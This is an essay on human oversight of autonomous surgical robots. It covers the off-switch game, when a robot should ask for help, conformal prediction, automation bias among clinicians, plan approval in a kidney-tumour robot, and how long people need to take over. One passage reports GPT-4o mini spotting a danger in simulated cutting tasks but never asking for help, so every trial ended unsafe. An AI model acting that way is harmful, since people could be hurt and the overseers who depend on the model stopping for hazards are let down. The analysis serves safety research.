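Waiting for confirmation prevents the harmful acts that the robot would carry out alone and keeps the good ones that it would lose by switching off. Suppose that a cut has a 98% chance of being worth 100 units and a 2% chance of being worth −1000. On average, acting is worth 98 − 20 = 78, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 98. Waiting therefore gains 20 over acting, which is the probability of harm times the loss (2% × 1000) and the most that any check could save.

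Human error changes the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

In this formula, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an act of value U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as the act gets better. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is better than acting alone if the robot is uncertain enough and the human's decisions follow the real value of the act closely enough. The paper's example of a case where waiting is worse is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do, and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason.

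A person who decides at random adds nothing in this game. The ask-or-act rule is consistent with this once R is set at the more realistic 25. If the surgeon rejects good and bad plans equally often (h = f), asking then makes things worse even when the answer is instant.

The model of human error is less convincing for surgery. The simulated human mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake, and rarely allows a disastrous act. But a surgeon who mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct makes a very serious error that looks like a correct step. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the human knows the value of the act and the robot does not. When the abdomen is inflamed, neither the surgeon nor the robot may know it. The game is therefore a good argument for building machines that accept correction, but a weaker one for expecting a pause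 to prevent a particular wrong cut.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, because overconfidence makes it hard to correct and underconfidence keeps it from achieving much. A surgical machine therefore needs a good estimate of p.

### Whether the machine knows its chance of error

The estimate of p is the weakest part of the rule. In the original example, a machine that estimates its chance of error at 0.4% will act alone. If the true chance is 2%, the average loss from acting alone is 20 units, compared with 14 from pausing, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

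Testing can establish an upper limit on the error rate, but this takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, a team would need about 600 independent cuts without an error. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, made 16 correct cuts on eight gallbladders, which is consistent with an error rate as high as 17%. Even a well-measured rate is an average, while the rule requires the probability that a particular cut in a particular patient is wrong. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that a machine that is allowed to ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask.

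One approach is to train several versions of the control software and see whether they agree. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) trains each version on a different random sample of the same human demonstrations. If the versions propose very different movements, the situation is probably new to the robot. Small errors can also cause failure in familiar situations, such as moving a fork close to somebody's mouth, so the method trains another program to estimate the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current position. The robot hands control to a person if disagreement is too high or the estimated chance of success is too low.

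This worked well on simple tasks. In a simulation, the trained robot threaded a ring over a peg in 73 of 100 attempts by itself and in all 20 attempts with human help available. A da Vinci robot routed a cable around four pegs in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. Leaving out either warning sign in the ring task cut the unaided success rate to 49%.

To limit demands on the person's time, the user sets a budget for how often the robot may interrupt, such as 1% of moments, and the software picks thresholds that produce roughly that rate. This is sensible when failure means a dropped ring, but not for surgery, because the calculation does not include the loss L. An operation in which 5% of moments are dangerous needs more attention than a 1% budget allows. *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), notes more generally that fewer interventions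 may reduce costs, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

Agreement can also be misleading, because versions trained on the same demonstrations can make the same mistake. Versions trained only on Hansen and colleagues' recordings, which left out abnormal anatomy, might all choose the left tube in a patient for whom it is the wrong one.

Surgical researchers have still started to use the method. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) describes a stitching system that returns control to the surgeon when its ensemble detects an unfamiliar situation. Most earlier systems switched control based only on the stage of the task. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports tests on a physical surgical robot handling soft tissue, with real people taking over. These tests are more demanding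 than those in most previous work, which used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors.

### Conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot following spoken or written instructions should ask for clarification. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may see a plastic bowl and a metal one.

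A language model proposes four next steps, adds "an option not listed here" and gives each option a confidence score. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 scenarios with known right answers and record the score the model gave the right answer in each. They then calculate a cut-off that the right answer should pass in, say, 85% of new cases. The robot discards every option below the cut-off. If exactly one option is left, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks a person.

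The robot is guaranteed to complete at least 85% of tasks if the new scenarios come from the same mix as the ones used for calibration, the person chooses correctly whenever the right option is on the list, and the robot then carries out that option successfully. The guarantee still holds with a worse language model, but the robot asks more questions. In one set of scenarios, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with the weaker GPT-3.5.

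In a test with a physical robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. The robot's plans were right 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out its plans, which the guarantee does not cover. Another physical robot, which sorted toy food, completed 74% of trials against a target of 75%, but it needed help in 92% of them.

Surgery would need a much higher target, and therefore more data. To guarantee 99.5%, conformal prediction needs at least 199 calibration cases. With fewer, it can never rule out an option, so the robot has to ask every time. An expert would also have to establish the right answer for each surgical case, which is much harder than labelling bowls.

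### Why a promise of success is not a promise of safety

A guarantee about task success doesn't reflect how much harm each failure causes. Suppose two robots each succeed in 95% of operations. When the first fails, it stops, which causes the patient 5 units of harm. When the second fails, it cuts the wrong duct, which causes 1000. The same guarantee describes both robots, but the first causes an average of 0.25 units of harm per operation and the second causes 50.

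The guarantee is also an average across cases. A robot could meet a 95% target while failing every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the total, such as people with a particular abnormal duct. Those patients have the most to gain from a pause, but the robot's confidence may be just as high for them as for other patients.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes closer to a guarantee about harm. People watch a robot at work, possibly in simulation, and stop it when it does something unsafe. The method uses these judgements to calibrate an alarm that misses at most a chosen share of unsafe runs. That limit is more relevant to an irreversible step than a success rate is, but it covers only dangers that the people watching recognised, so it would probably not cover a blade passing through hidden tumour.

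An alarm's sensitivity can also be set according to the stakes. FIPER, the system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), checks for unfamiliar camera images and for uncertainty in the robot's proposed movements. When it required both signs before raising an alarm, it predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm on either sign catches more failures and catches them earlier, but it also causes more false alarms. The paper suggests this setting for robots that could hurt people, which is what the ask-or-act rule implies when L is large and D is small.

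Newer systems try to predict the result of an action before the robot performs it. *Foresight* (2026) presents a failure detector built on a world model, software that predicts how the robot's next movements will change a scene. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a system that uses such predictions to choose between acting, asking for clarification and retraining. The system's target success rate assumes that the predictions always match what happens, which is a strong assumption for soft tissue, where the structure that matters may be out of sight.

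An AI model may recognise a danger without asking for help. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on simulated household and laboratory tasks. In one cutting task, GPT-4o mini identified the danger to a person in all 100 trials, but it never requested help, and every trial ended in an unsafe state. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so current models may well do better. The result still shows that testing whether a system notices hazards cannot replace testing whether it stops for them.

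### Fixed checks before irreversible steps

A machine might become better at judging when to ask as it gains experience. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) examines this for settings where some errors cannot be repaired. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trying everything, which is unacceptable for a surgical robot. The basic difficulty, which the paper calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem, is that if one of two unfamiliar actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent disaster, a machine cannot find out which is which without risking disaster.

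One proposed solution is to let the machine ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, the machine's average performance approaches the mentor's while its questions become increasingly rare. This is encouraging because it means safety does not always require a person to approve every step forever.

The main assumption is that what the machine learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Bile ducts are a hard case because two tubes can look almost the same when only one is safe to cut. The worst-case guarantee also improves very slowly. Its limit on the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the limit on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. Real systems may learn much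 faster than the proof guarantees.

Until a machine's estimate of p is reliable, it makes sense to have it ask before every irreversible step, however confident it is. In *Reasoning on Call* (2026), an AI agent similarly checks the object and its position before the robot's gripper grips or releases it, and also when progress stalls. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), recommends resolving uncertainty before an irreversible step, while correction is still possible. For the gallbladder sequence, this would mean the four interruptions, before the first clip and before the cut on each tube. Uncertainty alarms would still be useful during the other tasks, where trouble is harder to anticipate.

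Fixed checks require designers to know which steps are irreversible, but irreversibility can be a matter of degree. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) offers robot tasks with five kinds of irreversibility, including objects that fall out of reach, motors that burn out and boxes that the robot tapes shut before filling. Each kind has an adjustable setting. For example, the tape can range from easy to peel off to permanent. A surgical version could do the same for clips, which range from removable to damaging.

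A robot should also consider whether the answer is likely to help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, criticise earlier methods for assuming that human input is always equally useful. They trained an exploring robot on records of past interventions to predict how well it would do alone and how much a person would help. Their method led to fewer unnecessary alerts and better exploration than a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot got stuck or stopped making progress. They measured help by how much new ground the robot covered afterwards. For a surgical robot, the equivalent would be the catch rate, which is the share of wrong cuts that the surgeon's answer prevented.

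## What a person's approval before the cut is worth

A surgeon's check is only as useful as the share of errors it catches. The usual check is plan approval, in which a person explicitly consents to a displayed plan before the machine moves. The kidney-tumour robot is unusually thorough because it requires approval again before every cut. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it conflicts with their own judgement or the evidence. In the one experiment that measured this with suggested surgical cuts, surgeons accepted more of the wrong suggestions than they rejected.

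### How the kidney robot asks

The robot has to cut around a tumour it mostly cannot see. As it lifts the tumour away from the kidney, healthy tissue covers the tumour, and the organ's shape no longer matches the scan taken before the operation. To fill in what the camera misses, Kilmer and colleagues trained a neural network for each patient. They built a three-dimensional model from the patient's scan and simulated about 10,000 ways the kidney might look once cut and stretched. The network learned to infer from the visible surface which points inside are tumour, which belong to the margin of healthy tissue that should be removed with it, and which are kidney to leave behind.

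The system takes about a third of a second to capture a depth image and infer the hidden anatomy from it. The planner then displays a proposed cut and waits for the supervisor's answer. The first cut is a ring around the tumour, about 10 mm deep. A suction gripper then lifts the tumour while the robot cuts underneath it in steps of 3 mm, with a new image and a new request for approval before each step.

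The robot has four layers of protection. Two are the emergency shut-offs that the assistant and the supervisor control. The third is software that limits the cutter to 2 mm per second inside tissue, which gives the supervisor about three seconds to react as the cutter crosses a 6 mm margin. The fourth is plan approval, the only layer that makes a person look at the plan before the arm moves. Kilmer and colleagues regard it as the main safeguard against an unintended cut.

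### Eight tumours and 77 cuts

Kilmer and colleagues tested the robot on phantoms cast from four patients' scans, with two operations per patient. For comparison, they ran a version of the robot that took only one image, at the start, and they asked a kidney surgeon to operate by hand.

| | Robot, new image before each cut | Robot, one image at the start | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8 | 4 | 4 |
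| Tumours removed whole, with no tumour at the cut surface | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Average margin | 6.4 mm | 3.8 mm | 4.3 mm |
| Closest cut to the tumour, averaged over operations | 2.2 mm | Not measurable | 0.6 mm |
| Average kidney tissue removed | 11.6 cm³ | 7.4 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Average time | 12 min | 6.5 min | 3 min 46 s |

With new images, the robot made 77 cuts without entering a tumour. Its margins missed the 6 mm target by an average of 1.6 mm, and it tended to cut slightly too wide. The surgeon was three times as fast and removed less than half as much kidney. The surgeon's margins were less even. They were also thinner, partly by choice, because the surgeon had been told to operate as if on a real patient.

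The version with one image failed every time. It treated the tumour and its margin as a rigid block that moved with the gripper, but they stretched. In three operations it cut into the tumour, and the supervisor halted the fourth because the cutter came too close to the gripper.

Taking new images before each cut clearly made a large difference. It is harder to tell whether approval did, because Kilmer and colleagues did not test a version that took new images and cut without asking.

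### What the supervisor rejected

The supervisor rejected 20 of about 97 plans in the eight operations, or roughly one in five, and the other 77 led to cuts. Two operations had no rejections and one had eight. Rejections happened when the software separated the kidney badly from its background, so the network's picture of it differed substantially from what the supervisor could see.

This is a real benefit of approval, but it doesn't show how often approval catches a harmful plan. Nobody carried out the rejected plans, so nobody knows how many would have cut into the tumour.

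The rejections also took time. Two operations used the same patient's anatomy. The one with eight re-plans took almost 18 minutes and the one with a single re-plan took just under ten, or about a minute more per extra re-plan. Refitting the gripper, which lost suction three times on that patient's phantoms, may account for some of the difference. The extra minutes would matter in a patient whose kidney has no blood supply.

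Smaller errors are much harder to reject. In a separate test against CT scans, the network misplaced the centre of the tumour by an average of 2.1 mm during the deep cuts. The closest cuts passed only about that far from the tumour, and a supervisor cannot see an error of that size when tissue covers it. In the failed operations, the supervisor stopped the robot when two tools nearly touched in plain view, but did not stop the three cuts into a hidden tumour. Those operations are not a fair test of approval, because the supervisor could halt the robot but could not ask for a better plan.

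### How often surgeons accept a wrong suggestion

Morais, Godbole and colleagues measured a catch rate directly in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. According to a summary in a surgical newsletter, STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. Overlays that the researchers had mocked up to look like an AI system's output suggested where to cut. The surgeons accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions and 43 of the 71 wrong ones (60.6%), so their catch rate was 39.4%.

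How much an approval tells anyone depends on the gap between those two acceptance rates. Suppose that a surgical AI proposes the right cut 95% of the time and that surgeons respond to it as they did in the experiment. Out of 1,000 proposals:

| | Surgeon approves | Surgeon rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 731 | 219 | 950 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 761 | 239 | 1,000 |

The chance that an approved cut is right is:

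(0.95 × 0.769) / (0.95 × 0.769 + 0.05 × 0.606) ≈ 0.96

The surgeon's approval therefore raises confidence in the cut only from 95% to about 96%. A rejection is not very informative either, since about 92% of the proposed cuts the surgeon rejected were right.

This check is weak but has some value. If the robot re-plans after each rejection until the surgeon approves, and its new plans are as good as its old ones, the number of wrong cuts falls from 50 to about 40 per 1,000, and the surgeon has to review about 1,300 plans. When a wrong cut means a severed bile duct, ten fewer injuries could easily justify the extra reviews. But to reach 99% confidence, the surgeon would have to reject about 85% of wrong proposals while accepting right ones as often as before.

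The ask-or-act rule also gives a qualified answer. The calculation uses the earlier example's loss of 1,000 units for a wrong cut, a one-minute wait, and 5 units for re-planning plus the risk that the new plan is also wrong. With a 5% error rate and these surgeons, asking prevents about 18.6 units of harm and causes about 13.1, so asking is better. If the wait were longer than about six and a half minutes, asking would cause more harm than it prevents.

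Surgeons may catch more errors in a real operation than in the experiment, because they can pull the tissue aside or dissect further, which a still frame does not allow, and because a patient is at risk. But they may catch fewer when they are busy and have worked with a reliable system for months. The published percentages imply that about three in ten of the suggestions were wrong. Surgeons who see that many errors have good reason to be suspicious, and might be less careful with a system that is wrong one time in 20. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that hospitals cannot assume review works than as an estimate of how well it works.

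### Deference and difficulty

A surgeon may accept a wrong cutting line because the machine suggested it, or may have been about to choose it anyway. Only the first case is automation bias, but the acceptance rate counts both.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a way to separate mistakes doctors make by deferring to an AI from mistakes they would make on their own. An AI produced a diagnosis in every consultation, but only some of the doctors saw it. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its answer made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), while doctors who didn't see it made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, but at face value, about seven in ten of the errors that looked like deference would have happened anyway.

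If that also applies to surgeons, warning them not to trust the machine will only partly solve the problem. An inflamed gallbladder can mislead the surgeon and the software in the same way, and better evidence would then help the surgeon more than greater suspicion.

Some of the effect is still very probably deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

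Training in the use of AI does not seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

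The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the flawed-advice group, against 90.5% in the other. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI, so the rest did not look at its advice. The scores are also averages over all six cases, and the advice was flawed in only three. If those three cases produced the whole effect, the gap on them was about 28 points.

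The trial shows that doctors who had recently learned to question AI output could not reliably tell good advice from bad. It does not show that they would have done better without AI. The comparison group had correct advice, which probably raised its scores, so the gap between the groups includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice.

### Giving the reviewer separate evidence

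Approval adds information only if the reviewer has some that the machine lacks. The kidney robot's supervisor judges each cut partly from a picture drawn by the same network that located the tumour. If the network puts the tumour 3 mm too far to the left, the picture and the plan will contain the same error, so comparing them will not reveal it.

One study suggests that surgeons can judge an AI's answers too generously until they have something to compare them with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes how Leon and colleagues had heart surgeons rate AI systems' answers to 15 complex cases, then showed them expert answers and let them revise their ratings. The surgeons changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.6% the other way. However, most ratings stayed the same, and judging a written argument is quite different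 from judging a cut.

Separate evidence is difficult to get during a kidney operation. Surgeons can use ultrasound to find the tumour before they start, but the cuts leave air gaps that ultrasound cannot cross, and changing instruments prolongs the time the kidney goes without blood. Fluorescent dye shows up through only a few millimetres of tissue. A surgeon's sense of where the tumour lies is not a precise check either, since the surgeon in Kilmer and colleagues' comparison cut to within 1 mm of the tumour in every phantom. Kilmer and colleagues suggest adding ultrasound and dye images to the system and alerting the surgeon when these conflict with the network's output. If the practical problems can be solved, such alerts would be much more useful than a second look at the same picture.

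An independent check is easier in gallbladder surgery, because the surgeon can look directly at the tubes. The surgeon could mark the cystic duct before the machine shows which tube it has identified, so the machine's answer would not influence the surgeon's. A disagreement would be a reason to stop and dissect further. This would not help if both made the same mistake.

It would also let a hospital measure deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) used a similar comparison with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images once alone and once with AI support. AI support improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. This rate counts only cases that the expert had already got right, so it is a cleaner measure of automation bias than the 61% from the gallbladder experiment, and the two figures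 are not comparable.

A machine can also supply evidence and leave the choice of cut to the surgeon. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose incision lines for stomach operations with and without software that identified the anatomy, and expert surgeons scored the lines. With the software, the odds of an unsafe line fell by three quarters, and the average score rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. This result is the best argument against concluding from the other experiments that AI should be kept out of the decision. But the figures combine all the images, so we can't tell from them what happened when the software misidentified something.

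Evidence also has to be hard to ignore. *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian news report, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug, and an AI told them which patients were likely to respond. After each decision they learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the AI's classification even though the recoveries contradicted it, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the drug did not work at all. Having the surgeon mark the duct before seeing the machine's choice is a better safeguard than only having the duct in view, because the surgeon has to look at the duct to mark it.

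### Time and the number of requests

The evidence that people need enough time to review a plan is mixed, and extra time helps only if they use it to check something. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks and time limits among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. In Aubreville's experiment, time pressure did not make experts give up correct judgements more often, but it did seem to make the consequences worse, since their performance fell further when they relied on the AI. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than a surgeon could spend on each cut.

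The kidney robot presented about 12 plans per operation, or roughly one a minute. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that repeatedly accepting recommendations can shift a surgeon from active reasoning to "passive confirmation". This is plausible but rests on argument rather than measurement. The robot's supervisor was evidently still willing to reject plans, but eight short operations on phantoms are little evidence of what a surgeon would do in the hundredth operation on a patient.

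A more accurate machine makes it harder for a reviewer to stay alert for errors. If one plan in 200 were wrong, a reviewer who checked 12 per operation would see a wrong one about once every 17 operations. By then, approving would have been right almost every time for weeks.

The machine could make fewer requests by filtering out its own bad plans. Kilmer and colleagues note that their network can estimate its uncertainty, and that this estimate could trigger a new plan automatically. But the plans this removed would probably be the obviously bad ones, like many of the 20 that the supervisor rejected. The wrong plans that still reached the supervisor would look fine, so the measured catch rate might fall even as the whole system became safer. A hospital would have to measure the catch rate again after such a change.

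Asking only before irreversible steps, as with the four requests in the gallbladder sequence, is a simpler way to keep requests rare. The kidney robot can omit fewer requests this way, because every cut it makes is irreversible.

The timing of a request also matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that identifies the structures around the gallbladder, suggests that a prompt at a decision point may be easier to interpret than a permanently coloured view. It also warns that surgeons may ignore frequent, low-value alerts, and that an alert is useless if it arrives after a dangerous movement has begun.

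### Reasons and real alternatives

An AI's explanation gives the surgeon something to check, but it can also make a wrong proposal more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammography examinations three times: unaided, with AI advice, and with advice plus a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, and the radiologists often followed the wrong advice. The article concludes that AI can make an error more persuasive, which is a reason not to assume that heatmaps help. However, a study with only six readers cannot settle the question.

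A surgeon's approval is probably worth more when the surgeon can check the software's explanation. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the software's output but gives no reason to think the output is right. A gallbladder robot could instead report that it identified the cystic duct because exactly two structures enter the gallbladder and this is the wider one, and the surgeon could count the structures to check. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of explanation in surgery, so the advantage of the second is a reasonable guess.

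Precision can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that a probability with two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. The review of gallbladder software recommends that displays distinguish structures the camera can see from those the software has inferred, and that they avoid "green-light language" that implies permission to cut. On the kidney robot's screen, almost everything below the surface would be labeled as inferred.

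A reviewer also needs options besides rejecting a plan that looks wrong. The kidney robot's supervisor can reject a plan, but the next one comes from the same machine about a minute later. If a patient's kidney were without blood, a surgeon who had already rejected seven plans would be under pressure to accept the eighth. The surgeon should be able to take over by hand, cut a wider margin or stop. The review of gallbladder software similarly recommends letting surgeons hide the overlay, see the plain video and record that they disagree. These recommendations from specialists are sensible, but little experimental evidence shows how much any of them raises the share of errors that surgeons catch.

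### Approval and responsibility

Someone could accept all of this and still defend approval because, besides catching errors, it establishes who authorised the cut. A harmed patient can find out who made the decision, and a surgeon who must answer for a cut has a strong reason to look carefully before agreeing to it. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, the society behind the gallbladder guideline, treats a surgeon's passive acceptance of a wrong recommendation as a form of abdication.

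A person can be formally responsible for a decision without having much influence over it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether clinicians really decide when an AI "advises" them. In its example, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department follows the department's guideline and consults an AI about a patient with chest pain. If she accepts a wrong answer, it is odd to call the mistake simply hers. The paper reports that some methods reduce automation bias but none reliably removes it, and it argues for compensating injured patients without first proving that somebody was at fault.

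Its case is strongest for errors that the reviewer could not have detected. It is fair to hold a surgeon responsible for approving a cut through a duct that was in plain view, but hardly fair when the cut went through a tumour that the software had drawn in the wrong place. A record of what the screen showed at approval, and which parts the software had inferred, would make it possible to distinguish these cases. It would also make it harder for a manufacturer to cite the surgeon's approval as a safeguard against errors that the surgeon could not have seen.

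## How long a person needs to take over

Once the plan is approved and the machine starts to move, a supervisor can prevent harm only by stopping the machine or taking over the tool. The supervisor has to do this within the response window, the time between an error becoming visible and its harm becoming irreversible. With a slow cutting tool, the window may last a few seconds. Drivers need about that long on average to take back control of an automated car, and some need far longer. Nobody appears to have measured how long surgeons need to take over from an autonomous robot.

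### The parts of takeover time

Takeover time runs from the first sign of trouble, or from an alert, until the person is controlling the task effectively. Suppose the kidney robot's cutter drifts towards the tumour. The supervisor has to notice the drift, understand that it is not part of the plan, decide to halt the robot and reach the control. The arm then has to stop. The total is:

T = t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(move) + t(machine)

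The human parts overlap in practice, since a person may start to react before working out what is wrong. Separating them is still useful because they have different remedies. A louder alarm helps a person notice trouble but does little to explain it, and a better brake shortens only the last part.

How long a surgeon needs to notice a problem depends on who starts the takeover. The stitching robot in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* returns control when it meets an unfamiliar situation, so the surgeon gets a signal and only has to find out what prompted it. A surgeon who starts the takeover gets no signal, and noticing the problem may take longer than the rest of the takeover. Nagy and Haidegger say that a machine that requests a takeover should detect trouble and make the request as early as possible, while a machine that a surgeon interrupts should give up control safely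 and as quickly as possible.

A driver can also touch the controls before being in control of the vehicle. An international standard ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving", which some researchers interpret as the first touch and others as the first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, uses the second meaning. Studies usually count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake by more than 10%. The time people take to get their hands back on the wheel changes little between situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly reflex, so it is a poor measure of whether they understand what is happening.

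*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed recordings of 6,206 takeovers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time-to-collision (the time until the vehicles would meet at their current speeds) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, on average.

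A car takes time to slow down, so this does not mean that the drivers reacted badly. But a measurement that ended at disengagement would have recorded a completed takeover while the danger was still growing.

### The response window

When a tool is moving towards something it must not cut, the response window is the remaining distance divided by the speed:

W = d / v

The kidney robot cuts at no more than 2 mm per second and aims to stay 6 mm from the tumour. At top speed, a cutter that turned straight towards the tumour would reach it in 3 seconds.

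The person accounts for almost all of that time, because the machine stops quickly. Once the supervisor shuts down the control program, the software applies a controlled stop within 2 milliseconds on the cutting arm and 8 milliseconds on the gripping arm, according to Kilmer and colleagues. The arm then needs a moment to slow down. *ARTS* (2026) reports measured stopping distances for another research robot of 0.72 mm at 10 mm per second and 7.76 mm at 100 mm per second. Each is less than the tool would travel in a tenth of a second at its original speed.

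Three seconds is close to the best case, however, because it assumes that the supervisor sees the error as soon as the cutter leaves its path. If the drift becomes noticeable only after 2 mm, the supervisor has two seconds left. The robot's cuts also came closer to the tumour than planned. Their closest distance averaged 2.2 mm, which the cutter could cross in 1.1 seconds. If healthy tissue hides the tumour, the supervisor may see nothing wrong and so have no time to respond.

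Stopping the arm does not switch off the cutting current, so a motionless needle may keep heating the tissue around it until an assistant unplugs the power cable.

A stop button is even less useful with scissors. If the blades take half a second to close on a duct, the surgeon has half a second to notice the mistake and stop them, and almost everyone needs longer than that. *STITCH 2.0* (2025) describes a suturing robot that relies on a surgeon who is "ready to take over at a moment's notice". That is reasonable for stitches, which a surgeon can usually replace, but with scissors the surgeon has to decide before the blades start to close.

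### Setting the speed to suit the person

The same formula gives the highest safe speed for a given response time. If the person and the machine together need T seconds to stop the tool, then:

v(max) = d / T

The table applies this to the kidney robot's intended margin and to the average closest distance in its tests.

| Time needed to stop the tool | Highest safe speed, 6 mm from the tumour | Highest safe speed, 2.2 mm from the tumour |
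|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6.0 mm/s | 2.2 mm/s |
| 3 s | 2.0 mm/s | 0.7 mm/s |
| 10 s | 0.6 mm/s | 0.2 mm/s |
| 25 s | 0.24 mm/s | 0.09 mm/s |

At the robot's limit of 2 mm per second, a supervisor who needs three seconds to take over can do so in time if the full 6 mm is available. Where the cut passes 2.2 mm from the tumour, the robot would have to move at about a third of that speed for the same supervisor.

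The robot can already slow from 60 mm per second in open space to 5 mm per second near tissue. It could also slow down as its estimated distance from the tumour shrinks, but its network misplaces the centre of the tumour by about 2 mm on average. A designer should first subtract at least that much from the distance, which would reduce the speed limit for a supervisor who needs three seconds to take over from 2 to about 1.3 mm per second. Slower cutting also keeps the kidney without blood for longer, so designing for the slowest imaginable supervisor could do more harm than good.

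### Takeover times in driving

Most driving experiments use cars that let the driver look away but can ask the driver to take over. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and others pooled 520 such cases. Liang and colleagues report that the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the overall average was only 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take this as a warning that simulator times may not match those from real cars.

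Designing for the average takeover time would also leave a large minority of drivers without enough time, because most respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, which Wang and Zhou cite, drivers who faced no immediate hazard took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers were presumably in no hurry, so the upper figure doesn't show how long they would need in an emergency.

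Distraction tends to slow people down, particularly when the other task is mentally demanding, but heavy traffic can slow them more. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the time only to 2.76 seconds. Evidence on age is mixed. One study found that older drivers took 4.33 seconds to take over while reading and younger ones took 3.61, but the experiment on traffic found no significant difference between age groups.

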